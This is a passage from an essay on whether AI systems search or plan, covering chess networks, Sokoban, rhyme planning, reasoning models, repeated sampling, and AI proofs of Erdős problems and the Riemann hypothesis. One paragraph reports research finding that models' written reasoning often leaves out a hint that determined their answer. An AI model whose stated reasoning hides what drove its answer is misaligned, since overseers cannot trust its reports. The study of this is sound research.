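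A similar demonstration in a grandmaster would require disrupting the brain activity that represents one continuation. Jenner and colleagues have come closer to this with Leela than anyone has with a chess player. They call their result an existence proof. That is fair, because they chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead and can't say how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

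To search for the best line, a network must consider other lines and reject them, so representing the best line isn't enough to show that it searched. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers several possible sequences and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also finds that this look-ahead varies greatly from one position to another. These findings make an internal search more plausible, though a network could represent several lines without comparing their results.

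*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which an intermediate layer of Leela ranks the correct move first but the network plays another. The paper repeats Jenner and colleagues' experiments on these puzzles and concludes that look-ahead still operates but learned preferences override it. Finding look-ahead in a network therefore doesn't establish that look-ahead determines the network's move. A person can likewise see that a sacrifice works and then play a more natural-looking move.

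The clearest case of planning inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban-playing network with no built-in search. They could tell from its internal activations where it planned to push each box, and could change its behaviour by altering them. Its plans improved when it had extra time to compute before the first move. They compared the process to a parallel search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

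These experiments support the search claim about the present, at least for some networks and some positions. They also complicate comparisons such as DeepMind's test of AlphaGo Zero with and without search, because a network may still search internally after the search program written by its engineers is removed.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and nothing in this procedure requires it to plan how a sentence will end. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) tested whether the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets.

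The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Before the model had written any of the second line, the researchers found activity for both "rabbit" and "habit". If the model were improvising, it would look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", though "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

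So the model had chosen a rhyme in advance and adapted the earlier words to reach it. The two rhymes look like candidates in a very small search, held at the same time, as in the parallel settling that Jensen and colleagues proposed for the prefrontal cortex. But the experiment doesn't show that the model judged a line ending in "habit" to be worse. The other rhyme may just have been more active. The finding refutes the idea that a system that produces one token at a time can't plan ahead, but it is only modest evidence that such a system searches.

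### Reasoning in steps and trying again

Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, AI companies have trained language models to write out long reasoning before they answer. A model may try a substitution, reach a contradiction, then go back and try something else. Newell and Simon could have drawn the same kind of graph from this text as they drew for DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Such reasoning is search in the narrow sense, because the text contains the rejected candidates.

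Their warning about thinking aloud also applies to a model's written reasoning, which can show real trial and error and still leave out what determined the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

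A model can also search by answering the same question many times. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each try has a 2% chance of success, 100 tries all fail with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so at least one succeeds about 87% of the time. This assumes that every problem has the same 2% chance. If a model always solves two problems in 100 and never solves the others, its average is also 2%, but more tries would not solve any more problems.

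| Tries per problem | Solved if each problem has a 2% chance | Solved if two in 100 are certain and the rest impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 2% |

A correct answer among 100 is of little use unless something can pick it out. If a model solves a problem in 2% of its tries, 100 tries will yield, on average, two correct answers and 98 wrong ones. If a checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in 100, about a third of the answers it accepts will be wrong. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues used programming tasks with automatic tests, which served as a good checker. One model solved 15.9% of the tasks in one try and 56% when given 250 tries.

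Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* describes a variant in which models write several solutions and grade them themselves. The article compares this with students who work separately and then hand in only the best solution, which it considers unfair because contestants may not do this. Such a group would still be searching, and each student would still need to be able to produce a good solution.

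### Whether training adds abilities or selects them

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts many problems, and its weights are adjusted to make the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. This resembles Thorndike's law of effect. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

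They gave models before and after such training the same problems, with many tries at each. The trained models did better with one try, but given tens or hundreds of tries, the original models caught up and often solved more problems. Suppose an original model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate with one try at each problem rises from 26% to 45%. With 100 tries at each, the average is about 93% for the original model and only 50% for the trained one.

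Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the original models, and that training mainly made them favor the paths that earned rewards. But they found that a model could gain new patterns of reasoning by learning from the output of a stronger one.

Others disputed how far this result extends. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the original model could not solve in any number of tries. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that a model given hundreds of tries can reach a correct numerical answer through bad reasoning. When they counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, the trained model kept its advantage.

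Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested the question more cleanly by inventing functions that the model could not have seen before. They first trained it on each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two. The model could then combine more than two. So reinforcement learning can add a new ability, at least if combining known operations in a new way counts as one.

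A claim that a proof was "already present" in a language model also needs a limit on the number of tries. A model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited tries it would write almost any proof. If a proof has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ per try, saying that the model already had it is as empty as saying that a locksmith already has a combination because it is among the 10,000 possible settings. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by using hundreds of tries, but their result therefore applies only to the models they tested at that limit.

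The dispute is mainly about whether past search produced a model's good reasoning. If Yue and colleagues are right about a model, selection made its good reasoning frequent but did not create it, and its earlier training has to explain where that reasoning came from. Whichever side is right, the model may answer a given problem with or without rejecting anything.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The argument became more public in 2026, when AI systems began to solve well-known problems in mathematics, many of them posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). In May, an internal OpenAI model used tools from a distant branch of mathematics to refute Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes this result, which changed many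 minds.

Such announcements are poor evidence of how a system works. In a lecture published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao, a Fields Medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the help people gave. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged unsuccessful attempts at other major problems, but that the company hadn't disclosed how many.

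Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore fixed the problems and the budget beforehand in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures as of August 2026 that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small program, checks every step.

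A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further, less systematic attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets. Including the first run, the results were:

| Conjecture | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
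| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 attempts | – |

These numbers don't fit a model that has the same small chance of solving every problem. After first solving conjectures 74 and 126, Astra solved them again in all eight further attempts. The other four models failed on both, although they could spend as much as Astra's solutions had cost. Astra's success on these two therefore depended more on what it proposed than on how often it tried. The single successes on 548 and 571 look more like the result of repeated sampling, in which a second or third try can succeed. In total, the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved.

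In the search that settled Conjecture 1, the candidates that mattered were arguments, not sets of numbers. The conjecture concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two work, for example 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for any positive fraction, some set has a maximum below that fraction of 2ⁿ. Trying sets one at a time couldn't have established this for every fraction. Astra's argument used a sequence of matrices from which one can construct suitable sets.

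More problems were solved soon after the September run. Epoch AI's project page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026) notes that OpenAI has retracted some of the papers in that release because of mistakes.

On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean long. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

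### Search or understanding

Part of the disagreement arises because "search" can also mean looking up existing information. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom answered that it had only found published solutions Bloom didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland was also talking about lookup when he told Scientific American that it was a mistake to call such a model "just a search engine". A model had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on. Neither case is evidence of whether a model tries and rejects candidates.

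Some of these systems, taken as a whole, search in that sense by design, because they generate candidate solutions and test them. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a setup in which a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments and the proof checker Lean accepts only those that pass. Liam Price, who has solved Erdős problems without being able to verify the solutions himself, does something similar by hand. He has one copy of a chatbot write a solution and a fresh copy check it, and repeats this until a solution seems to work.

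In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when a polynomial mapping can be reversed. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the site Schneier on Security, suggests that the AI combined learned intuition with extensive computational search, since the counterexample was easy to check but hard to find. This is a reasonable guess, but outsiders couldn't observe the process.

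Other mathematicians stress how few candidates a model seems to need. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist at Cambridge, reported that GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved a problem at the first attempt after he had spent considerable time on it. Jared Lichtman of Stanford, quoted by Nature (2026), compared one AI proof to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention".

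Their examples count against brute force in its usual sense of trying very many candidates with little selection. There are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ ways to fill 1,000 characters using 50 symbols, so whatever proposes the proofs must be extremely selective. The examples don't count against heuristic search, because what Gowers saw as one attempt may have included hours of reasoning and many abandoned ideas. Even if a model abandoned none, its selectivity would still come from training.

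The writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel doubted that search could achieve much. Earlier, on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, he suggested that AI companies were stuck at about the level of GPT-4 and were getting better results from it by searching over drafts. He said he couldn't get a theory of everything from 10,000 physics undergraduates voting on one another's proposals. The Erdős results contradict his suggestion that the models had stopped improving, because the newest model solved conjectures that older ones couldn't with the same budget. But the results fit his doubts about search quite well, since Astra's 172 failures show how little repetition may achieve when the proposals aren't good enough.

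"Understanding" in this debate can also mean either people's understanding of a proof or the machine's. Tao said of the Riemann proof that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. James Maynard of Oxford called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds his remark that no human yet fully understands it. Both were talking about what people have learned. That matters a great deal to mathematics, but it doesn't bear on any of the three claims, because whether a machine understands a proof is independent of whether it has explained it.

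The mathematician and author Eugenia Cheng addresses the same-kind claim in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* She likens the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement but not mountaineering. McDermott had compared Deep Blue to an aeroplane to make the opposite point. Anything that keeps itself in the air is flying, but reaching a summit is mountaineering only if you climb. Her comparison shows where the disagreement lies but can't settle it, because one must first decide whether mathematics is more like flying or climbing.

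Boston Review lists several philosophers' accounts of what understanding a proof involves, including reconstructing the plan behind it and having the abilities needed to carry out such reasoning. On the second account, one could test a model's understanding by asking it to simplify its proof, adapt it to a related problem or find the step that fails in an altered version. Wouter van Doorn, an amateur who works with such models on Erdős problems, told Quanta that his final proofs are simpler and more general than ChatGPT's. A better model might remove that difference in performance.

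Checking a Lean proof requires none of these abilities. The kernel accepts a line if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, just as the two-line program inferred wet streets from rain. This is good evidence for the stopping claim when it comes to verifying an argument, even one 17 million lines long. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and people have to check that this is the statement they meant. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen and colleagues at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code for an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the accompanying paper. Hansen thought the code probably contained a valid solution anyway.

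People also still make some of the decisions about where to search. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he hadn't mastered. Bloom selected the 68 conjectures, and Erdős had thought most of them worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the right lemmas is harder than proving them. Their benchmark doesn't test whether a model can pose a good problem, though a model that proves a hard theorem presumably had to find some lemmas.

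It also can't easily distinguish a new idea from a new combination of old ones. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method, one that everybody had missed. People combine known methods too, so evidence that a machine had done so wouldn't by itself distinguish it from human mathematicians.

The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed what he calls the AlphaZero Test, which would remove most of what a theorem prover inherits from mathematicians. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes it, the prover would have to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without any outside data or theory. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974 with methods that mathematicians had taken decades to develop. A prover that passed could not have taken its ideas from human mathematics, but it might, like AlphaZero, have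 found them by search.
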